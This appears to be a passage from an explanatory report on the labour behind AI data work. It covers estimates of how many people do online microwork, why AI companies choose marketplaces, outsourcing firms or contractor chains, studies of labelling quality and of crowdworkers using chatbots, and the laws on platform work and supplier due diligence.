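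The program's predictions were rough. When the economists tested it on platforms it had not seen, the correlation between predicted and actual numbers was only 0.27. This has a limited effect on the total, because the missing platforms were mostly small and contribute only 14% of it.

The bigger uncertainty is how many of the 163 million accounts belong to people who have ever done any work. Only seven platforms made this information available. On average, 8.6% of their accounts had obtained work at least once, which gives:

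163 million × 8.6% ≈ 14 million

Some people have accounts on several platforms, and some accounts have several people behind them. Earlier surveys suggested that the average worker used 1.83 platforms and that about 21% of workers shared accounts or passed on work. Kässi and colleagues assumed that two people were behind each shared account, and adjusted the number accordingly:

14 million ÷ 1.83 × 1.21 ≈ 9.3 million

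The same steps give about 3.3 million accounts, or 2.2 million people, that had completed at least ten projects or earned at least $1,000.

The 8.6% is a weak basis for these estimates because the share ranged from 0.2% on one platform to 36.8% on another, with a median of 1.3%. Using the median would cut the 14 million to about 2 million, while Kässi and colleagues put the upper limit at 75 million. The count of registered accounts is fairly reliable, but the estimate of how many people have worked could easily be several times too high or too low.

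The test for regular workers also suits freelancers better than data workers. Ten projects could be months of work for a web designer, but someone tagging photographs might finish ten tasks in a few minutes. Miceli and colleagues cite this study and attribute about 10% of the 163 million, or 16 million, to microwork, but the study's main results do not separate microwork from freelancing.

### From 154 million to 435 million

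The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (2023) gives a range for the number of workers because its researchers used two quite different methods. The first resembles that of Kässi and colleagues but covers more platforms, including many regional ones. It produces an estimate of 154 million registered workers, adjusted for people who use several sites. The World Bank treats this as a lower limit, partly because it had little data on traffic to Chinese websites.

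The researchers used visits to the platforms' websites to estimate how many of these people were active. If a site has 10,000 visitors a month and 40% leave at once, 6,000 remain. The researchers assumed that 75.5% of those are workers and the rest clients, which gives 4,530 active workers before an adjustment for shared accounts. By this method, an average of 37% of registered workers are active, whereas the earlier study found that only 8.6% had ever worked. But the estimate is based on visits, so someone who looks through the available tasks every day and never gets one counts as active.

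The second method was a survey in 17 low- and middle-income countries in 2022. People who mistyped a web address or followed a dead link saw an invitation to answer some questions. Of the 7,015 who completed the survey, 956 had found short online tasks or jobs through a website or app in the past 12 months. The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's internet users, then used web traffic to estimate the numbers for neighbouring countries. In sub-Saharan Africa, for example, they estimated 17.5 million online workers in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Those three countries produced 80.6% of the region's visits to platforms, so the estimate for the whole region was:

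17.5 million ÷ 0.806 ≈ 21.7 million

The regional figures added up to 412.5 million. The survey had not covered North America, so the researchers added about 22 million from an older study to reach 435 million. The 22 million counts registered users, so it is not really comparable with the other figures, but it is too small to change the total much.

The way the survey found people is a more serious problem. Other researchers have found that this technique reaches too many young, male and educated people, and the World Bank's weighting may not have fully corrected for this. The World Bank also compared its results with estimates based on Vietnam's official labour force survey. For people who relied heavily on online work, the numbers for Vietnam and the Philippines were fairly close. When the comparison included people who did it on the side, the World Bank's numbers were more than four times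 higher. The estimate of 132.5 million "main" online workers therefore has better support than the headline figure of 435 million, although two countries provide limited evidence for a worldwide estimate.

The World Bank's range covers design, software development, consulting and translation as well as microwork, so neither end is a count of data workers, and data work may not make up most of the total. The summary of the European report by Miceli and colleagues presents the range, expressed as 4.4% to 12.5% of the world's labour force, as an estimate of microworkers, but the main text correctly describes it as covering freelancers too.

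### One country, five answers

France has a more precise count of people who do small data tasks. Le Ludec, Tubaro and Casilli (2019), in *How many people microwork in France?*, first tested the figures that platforms advertised. Foule Factory displayed 50,000 contributors on its website. The researchers posted their questionnaire there twice, 23 days apart, and used the same method of "catching" people that others had used on Mechanical Turk. The first round brought 505 answers and the second 492, and 89 people answered both times:

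505 × 492 ÷ 89 ≈ 2,792

This is less than 6% of the advertised number. It matches the platform managers' statement that they could mobilise up to 3,000 people over two months for this kind of task. As on Mechanical Turk, the overlap among busy users biases the estimate downward. But the researchers had asked people to answer only once, and anyone who complied was missing from the overlap, which biases the estimate upward.

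To cover the whole country, the researchers combined the platforms' own figures with visit data from seven platforms' websites, and adjusted for people who used more than one platform. They estimated that there were about 260,000 registered workers, 50,000 who did tasks at least once a month, and 15,000 very active ones, most of whom were on the platforms every week. Each group includes the smaller ones, so adding the figures together would count the very active workers three times.

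General surveys of platform work give much higher numbers for France, as Tubaro, Le Ludec and Casilli show in their later article:

| Who counts | People in France |
|---|---|
| Adults who do online clerical work, small tasks or "click-work" | About 2 million |
| Platform workers who do small tasks at least sporadically | About 900,000 |
| People registered on a microwork platform | About 260,000 |
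| People who do tasks at least monthly | About 50,000 |
| Very active workers | About 15,000 |

The largest figure is more than 130 times the smallest. Much of the difference comes from definitions. A count of clerical workers includes many people whose jobs have nothing to do with AI, and a count that includes anyone who tried one task two years ago will be larger than a count of people who log in every week. Official statistics don't resolve the difference, because labour force surveys mostly cover people's main jobs, many data workers earn too little to appear in tax records, and some don't think of the tasks as work.

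The French researchers describe their numbers as order-of-magnitude estimates. The numbers also predate the pandemic and the spread of chatbots, both of which probably changed how many people do this work.

### The people missing from every total

None of these counts includes the staff of outsourcing firms. Kässi and colleagues mention outsourcing as a separate kind of computer-based work that still needs better measurement. The World Bank asked survey respondents about tasks for which a digital platform coordinates the payment, so someone on a monthly wage in Antananarivo who labels images for a French start-up would have to answer no. The French count also leaves this person out, even though the labels go into a French product, because it covers only platform users in France.

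These employees should be easier to count than marketplace workers, since a firm knows whom it pays. But some also do call-centre work, so a statistical office would have to ask firms how many hours their staff spend on data work. Some firms might be reluctant to answer because of non-disclosure agreements with clients.

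## Why do AI companies buy from a marketplace, a firm or a chain of contractors?

An AI company that needs data work can post tasks on a marketplace, hire an outsourcing firm, or pay a supplier that passes parts of the job to other contractors. Marketplaces are quick to use and suit large batches of simple tasks that aren't confidential. Firms and chains of contractors suit work that needs training, close supervision or discretion. In a direct comparison, outsourcing firms labelled images much better than Mechanical Turk workers and charged less. The experiment does not show that this was because of how the firms organised the work.

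### The cost of using a market

The economist Coase (1937) asked in *The Nature of the Firm* why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. Every worker could instead sell each piece of work separately on the open market. Yet inside a firm, employees who move to another department usually do so because they were told to, not because that department offered a better price.

He answered that using a market takes time and money. A buyer has to find out the going price, then negotiate a contract for each transaction. An employment contract replaces many of these contracts with one. The worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits, and the employer can settle the details later, which is useful when it does not yet know exactly what it will need.

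Managing people also costs money, and Coase expected the cost of handling each extra transaction inside a firm to rise as the firm grew. A firm should therefore expand until handling one more transaction itself costs as much as buying on the market or from another firm. An AI company that finds a marketplace too much trouble may still not want to manage labellers itself, because an outsourcing firm that already has offices and team leaders can manage them for less.

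Suppose a marketplace task costs a client six cents including commission, and the client wants three opinions on each image, or 18 cents per image. An outsourcing firm charges $1,000 to train its staff and then eight cents per image. The two cost the same when:

*N* = $1,000 ÷ ($0.18 − $0.08) = 10,000 images

The marketplace is cheaper for a smaller batch and the firm for a larger one. If the client must also spend $500 of staff time screening marketplace workers and removing bad answers, the firm becomes cheaper above 5,000 images. These prices are invented, but they show why a low reward per task doesn't always make a marketplace the cheapest choice.

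Mechanical Turk made it practical to buy work in amounts too small to justify negotiating a separate contract, such as five cents' worth. Coase pointed out that an invention such as the telephone could make firms smaller if it reduced the cost of using the market more than the cost of managing people. The internet has reduced both costs, by letting a client hire thousands of strangers and a manager in Paris supervise a team in Antananarivo.

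### Buying from a supplier you know

A company can also keep buying from a supplier it trusts, an arrangement that is neither an anonymous market nor a hierarchy. For *The Sources and Consequences of Embeddedness for the Economic Performance of Organizations*, Uzzi (1996) interviewed 43 people at 23 clothing firms in New York. Many workshops there could do much the same job, and a new one was cheap to set up, so one might expect buyers to look only for the lowest price.

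The firms made such arm's-length deals, but they also had embedded ties, which they called "special" or "close" relationships. Partners with these ties solved problems together. One manufacturer said that if a trusted partner had a problem with some fabric, the partner would not just refuse to pay, and the two might agree to make a short jacket instead of a long one. On Mechanical Turk, a requester could reject work and keep it without paying.

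Another executive said that a factory familiar with the company's clothes would notice when a rushed pattern did not work, while a new factory would follow it and produce a bad garment. Labelling guidelines cause similar problems, but a long relationship between two companies does not guarantee that anyone will fix them. The Indian labeller who objected to the rule about dry grass, for example, failed to persuade his superiors.

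Uzzi also analysed data on New York dress firms and found that those in close networks were more likely to survive, but only up to a point. In *Social Structure and Competition in Interfirm Networks*, Uzzi (1997) explains that relying too much on close partners can leave a firm vulnerable to sudden shocks or unaware of what is happening elsewhere. An outsourcing firm with one big client is vulnerable to such a shock, and the Indian labellers lost their jobs this way when a client left. The client, in turn, may not hear about a better supplier.

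### Speed, secrecy, control and liability

A marketplace can supply a lot of people quickly. The ImageNet team, for example, did not have to recruit or manage any of its labellers as staff. When a project ends, the client stops posting tasks. A marketplace can also provide variety. A company that wants recordings of many accents will get more accents from people at home in different regions than from 50 colleagues in one office.

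Clients that need secrecy have reason to use an outsourcing firm, which chooses who works on a task and can hold them to secrecy. A client that posts a task to an open pool of workers cannot control who sees it. The distance between client and worker seems to matter less than this control. Tubaro and colleagues found that workers in Madagascar updated maps for military purposes, which required access to sensitive data.

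Firms give the client more control over how people work than a marketplace does. Coase noted that, in law, an employer can tell a worker what to do and how to do it, while an independent contractor only has to deliver the agreed result. A requester on Mechanical Turk could write instructions and reject answers, but could not watch the work or correct a mistake halfway through. A chain of contractors can provide daily supervision without making the client an employer.

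The choice of supplier also affects who is liable when something goes wrong. An employer has duties over pay, hours and safety. A marketplace client avoids most of them by using contractors, and a client of an outsourcing firm leaves them to the firm. According to Tubaro and colleagues, deep labour platforms in France worked with other suppliers to reduce their liability and to have workers who were reliably available but easy to add or drop. Coase observed that governments often treat a market transaction differently from the same work done inside a firm. His example was a sales tax, which a company can avoid by making something itself. Employment law instead gives an AI company a reason to buy the work from outside.

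Coase's theory also suggests a more innocent reason for long chains. A Spanish recruiter may be better than an American technology company at finding people, and an Italian contractor may be better at managing them. The chain lowers costs only if the specialists' skill saves more than their profit margins add. Without access to the contracts, it is hard to tell whether the maker of the voice assistant described earlier mainly wanted to save money, stay flexible or limit its responsibility.

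### Which work goes where

Before their fieldwork, Tubaro and colleagues expected the choice to depend on what the data work was for. Preparation often requires large amounts of varied data, and they thought arm's-length deals on a marketplace would be enough for that. Verification and impersonation are usually smaller jobs with stricter standards. Workers may also need to understand a company's technology or keep quiet about its failures, so they expected companies to give these jobs to suppliers they trusted.

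The three main cases broadly fit this pattern, but with exceptions:

| Function | Where it fits the pattern | Where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Marketplaces in France and Venezuela | Firms in Madagascar |
| Verification | Chains in France, formal firms in Madagascar | No clear exception |
| Impersonation | Chains in France, formal firms in Madagascar | Informal businesses in Madagascar |

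Firms in Madagascar did a lot of preparation, including data entry for online shops, the transcription of newspaper articles and the military maps. Outside this study, car companies turned to specialised suppliers for street scenes, which are also training data. The fact that a task is preparation is therefore little help in predicting who will do it.

Tubaro and colleagues argue that firms offer more secure contracts in return for discretion about impersonation. The informal businesses are another exception, because relatives and friends worked there without any contract. Family loyalty may have kept them quiet instead. Mechanical Turk was also an exception, because Amazon openly sold impersonation there and had no secret to protect.

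A simpler explanation is that companies choose a supplier according to how difficult and sensitive the work is. Tubaro and colleagues give a similar explanation. Verification and impersonation usually involve more secrets than tagging dogs in images, so they usually go to trusted suppliers. Preparation does too when it involves military maps. To separate this explanation from the one based on function, researchers would need to compare tasks with the same function but different levels of secrecy, and the study did not count tasks this way.

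Companies often give quality as their main reason. European AI companies told researchers that long-term contracts with Malagasy suppliers brought better data. A marketplace cited poor quality when it limited Venezuelan workers' access to tasks. The companies and the marketplace both had an interest in defending their decisions. They also meant different things by quality, since a collection of selfies needs many different faces, while checks of a voice assistant need to be accurate.

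### A test with surgical images

Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, gave the same job to Mechanical Turk workers and to four professional annotation companies, whose employees mostly label data full-time in an office. The job was to outline the surgical instruments in frames from videos of keyhole surgery. Each of the five providers labelled 234 frames four times with each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 14,040 labelled images. Of the 864 people who took part, 708 were on Mechanical Turk and 156 worked for the companies.

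To measure accuracy, the researchers compared each outline with a high-quality reference outline and calculated the Dice score:

Dice score = 2 × overlapping area ÷ (area of the worker's outline + area of the reference outline)

If each outline covers 100 pixels and they share 80, the score is 0.8. A perfect outline scores 1. A score of zero counted as a severe error, such as when the worker missed an instrument completely.

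With the shortest instructions, the median Dice score was 0.93 at the companies and 0.67 on Mechanical Turk. On 936 images each, the median company still made 307 severe errors, compared with 549 by the Mechanical Turk workers.

The shortest instructions had 168 words. A second version had 446 words, with more examples and some unusual cases, but the extra text made no clear difference. The third version had 961 words and added pictures, which helped everyone. Compared with the second version, it reduced severe errors by 13.6% on Mechanical Turk and by a median of 34.4% at the companies. Most of the gain came on difficult images, such as those with overlapping instruments or poor light.

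In a separate survey of 298 professional annotators, unclear instructions were the most common cause of problems in their daily work. The annotators had also expected longer text to help, but it did not in the experiment.

Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Assured*, used more images and also examined the cost of the work and the effect of the companies' own checks. About 20% of the images from Mechanical Turk were spam, which the researchers defined as deliberately poor work done to collect the payment, while the companies submitted none. Even with the spam removed, the share of images free of severe errors was more than twice as high at each company as on Mechanical Turk. The companies also charged less, between 24.5% and 81.5% of what the same work cost on Mechanical Turk.

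The internal checks hardly improved the work, though clients often see them as a major advantage of a firm. Experienced staff reviewed every image and could correct it before delivery. With the longer instructions, these checks left the median Dice score unchanged at two companies and raised it by less than 2% at the other two. Most of the severe errors remained, although the checks helped with some difficult images, such as those with dark or overlapping instruments. Better instructions improved the results much more and were relatively cheap to produce.

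The 2022 and 2024 papers used the same collection of surgical videos, the same three sets of instructions and 708 Mechanical Turk workers. They probably share much of their data, so the later paper does not independently confirm the earlier one. The annotation company understand.ai had a commercial interest in the 2022 study. It supplied the labels and paid for part of the work, and Tim Rädsch had worked there. However, the four companies did not know they were in an experiment, so they had no special reason to try harder.

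### Why did the companies do better?

The researchers accepted only Mechanical Turk workers with an approval rating of at least 98% and at least 5,000 approved HITs. These limits were much stricter than most requesters used, so careless selection does not obviously explain why a fifth of the images were still spam. The spam suggests that the rating was a poor guide to how carefully someone would work. But the researchers had also chosen companies with a good record on large projects, so they did not compare a typical company with a typical crowd.

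Practice is a more likely explanation. Each professional labelled 72 images, while each Mechanical Turk worker labelled four. The longest instructions therefore came to about 13 words per image for a professional and 240 for a Mechanical Turk worker, who had much less reason to study them carefully. The professionals also did this kind of work for more hours a week. The two groups used different software, but no one in either group had used theirs before.

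Pay may have mattered too, but the papers do not report what the workers earned. The researchers say they paid Mechanical Turk workers fairly, but those workers still had more to gain from rushing than salaried employees did. The companies' lower prices do not prove that they were more efficient, because the annotators recruited for the 2022 study were in countries with low labour costs, while many Mechanical Turk workers lived in the United States.

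Trust and joint problem-solving cannot explain much of the result. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers refused to answer the companies' questions about the instructions. This removed one of the main benefits that Uzzi found in close relationships, and the companies still did better. The gap might be larger in a normal project, where staff can ask questions.

The checks may have discouraged spam, even though they rarely improved the outlines, because annotators at the companies knew that a more experienced colleague would look at their work. The researchers did not measure this effect, and comparing the images before and after a check does not reveal it.

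Researchers could test how much the organisation itself matters by randomly assigning similar people to a marketplace or a managed team, with the same pay, training and number of images. If the gap between the two disappeared, a marketplace could match a firm by training people and giving them steady work. The marketplace would then closely resemble a firm, since training and steady work are much of what a client pays a firm to provide.

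The results also cover only one difficult kind of labelling. The Mechanical Turk workers might have done better on a simpler task. A client could also have combined several people's outlines to remove individual mistakes, as the ImageNet team did with votes, but that would have added to the cost of Mechanical Turk, which was already the most expensive option.

### Workers who used language models

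A marketplace client also cannot see how a worker produced an answer. In 2023, researchers began to suspect that some crowdworkers were giving their tasks to chatbots. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested this by asking Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical research in about 100 words. They paid $1 per summary, or about $15 an hour by their estimate. After removing duplicates, they had 46 summaries from 44 workers.

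General-purpose detection tools were not good enough. One identified only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT. They trained their own program on 320 ChatGPT summaries, the 16 original texts, and 128 summaries that people had written for an earlier study, before ChatGPT existed. The program was right 99% of the time on summaries that were not in its training data.

The program calculated the probability that a language model had written each new summary. It flagged 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) at a threshold of 50%, and 15 (33%) at a stricter threshold of 98%. The often-quoted range of 33% to 46% comes from these two thresholds and does not include the uncertainty from such a small sample, which widens the range to between 20% and 61%.

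The researchers also recorded when workers typed and when they pasted text. Five summaries involved no pasting, and the program classed all five as human. Many people copied phrases from the original text, so pasting alone did not prove that someone had used a chatbot. But among 13 pasted summaries that had little wording in common with the original, the program flagged ten at the stricter threshold. The program had no information about pasting, so these results make the estimate more credible.

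It is still an estimate for one task. Summarising a medical text is slow for a person and easy for a chatbot, so the temptation was unusually strong. Suppose such writing made up 10% of the tasks on a platform and workers used a chatbot for 40% of it, but for only 2% of everything else. The rate for the whole platform would be:

0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 2% = 5.8%

Nobody knows the real shares for Mechanical Turk, so the experiment cannot provide a rate for the platform. It shows that a requester who wanted human writing in mid-2023 had a good chance of getting text that a person had not written.

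The task seems to have mattered more than the platform. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave the same task to 168 people on Prolific a month later and estimated that about a third had used a language model. In a later experiment with 720 people, use fell from about 28% to 16% when they both directly asked people not to use a language model and made copying difficult. Of 31 workers whose answers were almost certainly machine-written, only 11 said that they had used ChatGPT.

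The machine-written summaries kept more of the important keywords than the human ones (40% against 31%), but they were also much more alike. They might satisfy a client that only wants a decent summary, but they don't meet the needs of a researcher who wants to know how people summarise or an AI developer who wants to train a model on human writing.

### What later studies found

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a series of surveys with 250 people in total and found that the share of answers written with a language model ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. The participants were split across surveys that differed in length and in their measures against chatbots, so each group was small. The gap is too large to ignore, but the 80% figure is not a reliable rate for Mechanical Turk as a whole.

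The share of Prolific workers who have ever used a chatbot for a survey is much larger than the share of submissions written with one. In research described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used language models for some of their survey work. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) combines a survey of 2,500 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026, and concludes that such submissions are rare. Both findings can be right, because if a third of workers used a chatbot for one submission in 50, only about 0.7% of all submissions would be affected.

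Software that completes surveys without a person is a separate problem. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, writes that his company's researchers compared 5,200 participants on ten platforms and found signs of such software in at most 1% of cases on every platform except Mechanical Turk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* puts the figure for Mechanical Turk at 16%. Prolific was a competitor and benefits from this result, but an outside researcher interviewed by Retraction Watch called the analysis rigorous.

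Prolific is also a marketplace, so it is hard to attribute these differences to the marketplace model. Prolific advertises that it checks participants' identities, according to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025). The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that researchers had moved away from Mechanical Turk because its competitors offered better quality controls. The workers who stayed on Mechanical Turk may also have differed from those who left. None of these studies measured language-model use inside outsourcing firms, where managers can watch screens and block websites but staff have daily targets to meet.

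Stricter controls can also harm honest workers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports the experience of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers through crowdsourcing. Of these, 44 had seen text they believed was machine-written. They mostly relied on clues such as an "AI-like" style, which a fluent human writer may share. Seventeen of the 44 had rejected submissions and 17 had blocked workers, some of whom may have written their answers themselves.

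Better pay might reduce chatbot use by attracting more careful people, or by giving the same people a reason to do the work themselves. It might also attract more cheats. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026), in *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, have registered a trial to separate the effects of pay and bonuses on who takes part from their effects on how participants behave. They plan to finish by the end of December 2026.

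## Would employee status solve the problem, and which laws reach the rest?

Employee status would give many data workers a minimum wage, notice of dismissal and sick pay. It would not make their jobs secure, because the company buying the work could still switch suppliers. Since 2025, outsourcing firms in Barcelona and Nairobi have announced more than 3,000 redundancies after losing contracts with Meta, and the people affected were employees. Most new laws on platform work cover the worker's dealings with the platform. Laws that put duties on the buyer apply only to very large companies, and the main European one will not take effect until 2029.

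### The case for contracts

According to much of the early research, data workers do badly because they are contractors. If that is right, the obvious remedy is *reclassification*, which means treating people who work like employees as employees, whatever their contract says.

Employee status could improve workers' pay and legal protection. In the ILO's 2017 survey, the median American on Mechanical Turk earned $5.63 an hour, counting unpaid time. An employee would have been entitled to at least $7.25, which is 29% more. A requester could not have kept work and refused to pay for it, and a worker whose account Amazon closed might have had a claim for unfair dismissal.

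A minimum wage does less for people who are short of work. The Egyptian marketplace workers described earlier already earned more per hour than a full-time worker on the minimum wage, but they found only about 12 hours of work a week. Employee status would help them only if it came with guaranteed hours, and many ordinary part-time contracts guarantee few.

### The case against outsourcing

Tubaro and colleagues blame outsourcing instead. They start from relational inequality, a sociological theory that pay depends partly on who can make a claim on a company's income. An engineer at an AI company can ask for a raise, point to what a colleague earns or threaten to leave. Someone who labels images for a supplier helps produce the same income but has nobody at the AI company to ask for more pay.

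Outsourcing therefore lets the lead firm use people's work, and often set strict standards for it, without managing them or deciding their wages. A few large buyers can make many suppliers compete with one another, which keeps down the price of the work and the wages that suppliers can pay. If the supplier is in a poorer country, its workers also have fewer good alternatives. Tubaro and colleagues predicted from this that all data workers would have low pay and poor conditions, with or without an employment contract.

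Their three main cases fit the prediction. Pay in Madagascar was steadier partly because a supplier negotiating a large deal has some bargaining power. But the suppliers were often short of money and paid about as much as other local outsourcing firms. On the marketplaces that French and Venezuelan workers used, complaining took so much effort that some workers gave up even when they only wanted to report a technical fault.

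### What the case studies can show

A contract was not enough in Madagascar, but that does not mean contracts matter little. When we compare employees in one country with contractors in another, we see only the total of several differences:

difference in pay = effect of contract + effect of country + effect of task + effect of who takes the job

The median American on Mechanical Turk earned more than four times as much per hour as a data worker with a contract in Madagascar. We can't infer the effect of a contract on pay from this comparison, because the other differences between these workers are large enough to hide it.

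A proper test would need four groups of similar people in one country, all doing the same work:

| | Works for a supplier or through a marketplace | Works directly for the lead firm |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | A | B |
| Employee | C | D |

The gap between A and C would measure how much a contract benefits people outside the lead firm. The gap between C and D would measure how much employees lose through outsourcing. The first gap should be large if the common view is right, and the second should be large if Tubaro and colleagues are right. Researchers have described workers in all four groups, but in different countries and jobs.

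The outsourcing theory has trouble explaining the start-up in Bangalore, which employed its data analysts directly. A defender of the theory could reasonably reply that the company still excluded them by keeping them apart from its technical team. But then a company can exclude people without outsourcing their work, and if any badly paid group counts as excluded, the theory could become impossible to disprove. Researchers would have to measure exclusion separately from pay, for instance by asking whether data workers get the same bonuses as other staff or can negotiate with the people who set the budget.

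The randomised trial at Sama measured the value of a Sama job as a whole, not of the contract alone, so it does not settle whether employee status would solve the problem either.

### When the client leaves

Two recent rounds of layoffs show what an employment contract can and can't do. In April 2026, Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported that Sama had tried and failed to keep the work, then issued redundancy notices under Kenya's Employment Act. In Barcelona, a Telus subsidiary had already cut 2,062 jobs in 2025 after Meta ended its content moderation contract, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026).

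The contracts gave the workers some rights, though they did not save these jobs. Kenyan law requires at least a month's notice and severance of at least 15 days' pay for each full year of service. Someone who had stayed at Sama for 25 months, the average in the trial, would get at least 30 days' pay. In Barcelona, the main unions negotiated a redundancy package. When Amazon closed Mechanical Turk, it owed no severance even to people who had worked there since 2008.

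A contract also helps only if the employer keeps to it. In the survey by Pidoux and colleagues and the African Content Moderators Union, 11 of the Sama workers with contracts for six to eight hours a day (46%) said they worked more than eight. Seven of the 63 people who answered a question about contract length had no contract. These respondents may not be typical, but their answers show that employment law needs enforcement as well as coverage.

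The two explanations seem to address different parts of the problem. An employment contract mostly affects how an employer must treat workers while there is work and how it must let them go. The lead firm has more influence over how much work there is and how much money reaches the supplier. Reclassifying workers as employees can improve how employers treat and dismiss them, but it does little to change the amount of work or the money available for it.

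### The EU Platform Work Directive

The most ambitious attempt at reclassification is the European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024 with no government voting against it and Germany abstaining. As Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026) explains, the directive creates a *rebuttable presumption* of employment. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the worker is presumed to be an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

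Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania did so on time (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About half of the countries without a law were still debating one the day before the deadline, and France was still drafting its own (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Unions also warned that some governments planned to weaken existing protections (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*).

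The delay matters because a worker generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until France puts the directive into national law, a data worker in Paris cannot rely on the new presumption in a dispute with a platform. The European Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to court, but that takes time.

The directive covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides, and it applies wherever the platform is based, as long as the person works in the EU. It does not protect someone in Caracas or Antananarivo who labels images for a European company.

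Data workers played only a small part in the debate. Miceli and colleagues brought a panel of them to a forum at the European Parliament in February 2024, where unions and campaigners were pressing for the directive. They argue that policy had focused on drivers and riders and neglected the problems of people who work alone at home, such as isolation, misuse of personal data and exposure to disturbing material.

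### Two rulings on small tasks

The presumption depends on direction and control, which may be hard to prove on an open marketplace. In April 2022, the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, overturned an appeal court's conviction of the company Clic and Walk for concealing employment. The company's app paid people small sums to photograph products in shops or answer questions about their shopping.

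The court reasoned that users could abandon a task at any point and received no instructions while doing it. The company could not supervise them during the work or discipline them for ignoring its directions. It checked the results and could refuse to pay for a task done badly, but the court did not think this made it an employer.

Most of that reasoning would also apply to Mechanical Turk. A lawyer for the workers might reply that the approval rating was a form of discipline. Whether a court accepted this argument could decide the case.

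A Brazilian court, by contrast, found that the workers of another platform, Ixia, were employees. Each court applied its own country's law to a different business, so the two rulings do not legally conflict. But they show that there is no general answer to whether people who do small online tasks are employees.

Under the test, a platform that trains people, sets their hours and monitors them closely is more likely to count as an employer than one that leaves them alone. The presumption may therefore help workers on managed platforms more than people on open marketplaces, who usually have the least support. A platform could also loosen its control to avoid becoming an employer.

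Marketplace workers may gain more from another part of the directive, which also covers the self-employed. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), it gives people a right to information about automated systems and to human review of significant decisions. The Mechanical Turk workers whose accounts Amazon suspended in 2024 struggled to get even an explanation.

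### The subcontracting gap

Reclassification works best when it is clear who the employer should be. Bronowicka and Kocher's (2026) *Employees without Employers* discusses the problem of subcontracting in German food delivery. The Bundesrat, Germany's upper house of parliament, had called for a rule requiring delivery platforms to employ their riders directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher support a ban on subcontracted labour.

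Such a rule would simplify many deep labour chains, but it might still miss the company with the most money. For the voice assistant worker in France, it would make the Chinese platform the employer in place of the Spanish recruiter and the Italian manager, while the American lead firm would remain a customer.

Under the EU directive's milder rule on intermediaries, people who work for a platform through a subcontractor must have the same protection as those who deal with the platform directly. Governments can make both the platform and the subcontractor liable, which helps if the subcontractor disappears without paying. Again, the rule covers companies between the platform and the worker, not the lead firm, which is the platform's client.

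### Duties on the buyer

Tubaro and colleagues want governments to combine labour law with technology regulation, economic development and *due diligence* laws, which require a company to look for abuses at its suppliers and address them. This follows from their diagnosis, since it puts duties on the lead firm itself.

France passed the first broad law of this kind in 2017. Its duty of vigilance applies to companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, counting their subsidiaries. They must publish and carry out a plan that identifies serious risks to human rights, health and safety among their subsidiaries, subcontractors and regular suppliers. A court can order a company to comply, and victims can sue for harm that a proper plan would have prevented.

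Such a law might cover only some of the companies behind the shop cameras watched from Madagascar. A large French retail chain could be big enough to fall under it, but the company that sold the cameras and sent the work to Antananarivo would probably be too small. The retailer might have to check its camera supplier, but it could argue that it had no regular business relationship with the people watching the images, or even that it did not know about them. Tubaro and colleagues accept that these laws would need changes to cover small AI start-ups.

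The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 was meant to create similar duties across Europe. It originally covered European companies with more than 1,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €450 million. After a campaign to reduce paperwork, the EU raised the thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, and put off the start until July 2029. Companies from outside the EU are covered if their turnover within it exceeds €1.5 billion.

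The largest American technology companies should still pass that test. The directive has an advantage over reclassification because its list of rights includes a living wage for employees and a living income for the self-employed. In principle, it could cover both a labeller in an office and a contractor at home, in any country. But the later changes removed the EU-wide rule on compensation, so workers who want damages will depend on national law. Companies can also focus on the parts of their supply chains where they think harm is most likely, and may overlook data work if they think of it as software.

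### A treaty on platform work

In June 2026, the International Labour Conference, the yearly meeting where governments, employers and unions set the ILO's standards, adopted Convention 193, the first global treaty on platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States and New Zealand voted against it and the United Kingdom abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), which lists data labelling and content moderation among the kinds of work the treaty covers.

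The treaty protects platform workers "regardless of their classification of status in employment". All of them have the right to organise, bargain collectively and work safely, but other rights still depend on status. Employees must get at least the minimum wage, while governments only have to consider whether to extend this to the self-employed. Self-employed platform workers must have the same access to social security as other self-employed people, which in some countries is very little.

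The ILO's 2026 convention on platform work requires governments to judge employment status mainly by the facts. In an article-by-article commentary, *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, De Stefano (2026) thinks that ratings, automated pricing and the power to close an account can all be evidence of control. That reading would help marketplace workers more than the Clic and Walk ruling did. But De Stefano advised the workers' side during the negotiations, and a platform's lawyers may read the same words differently.

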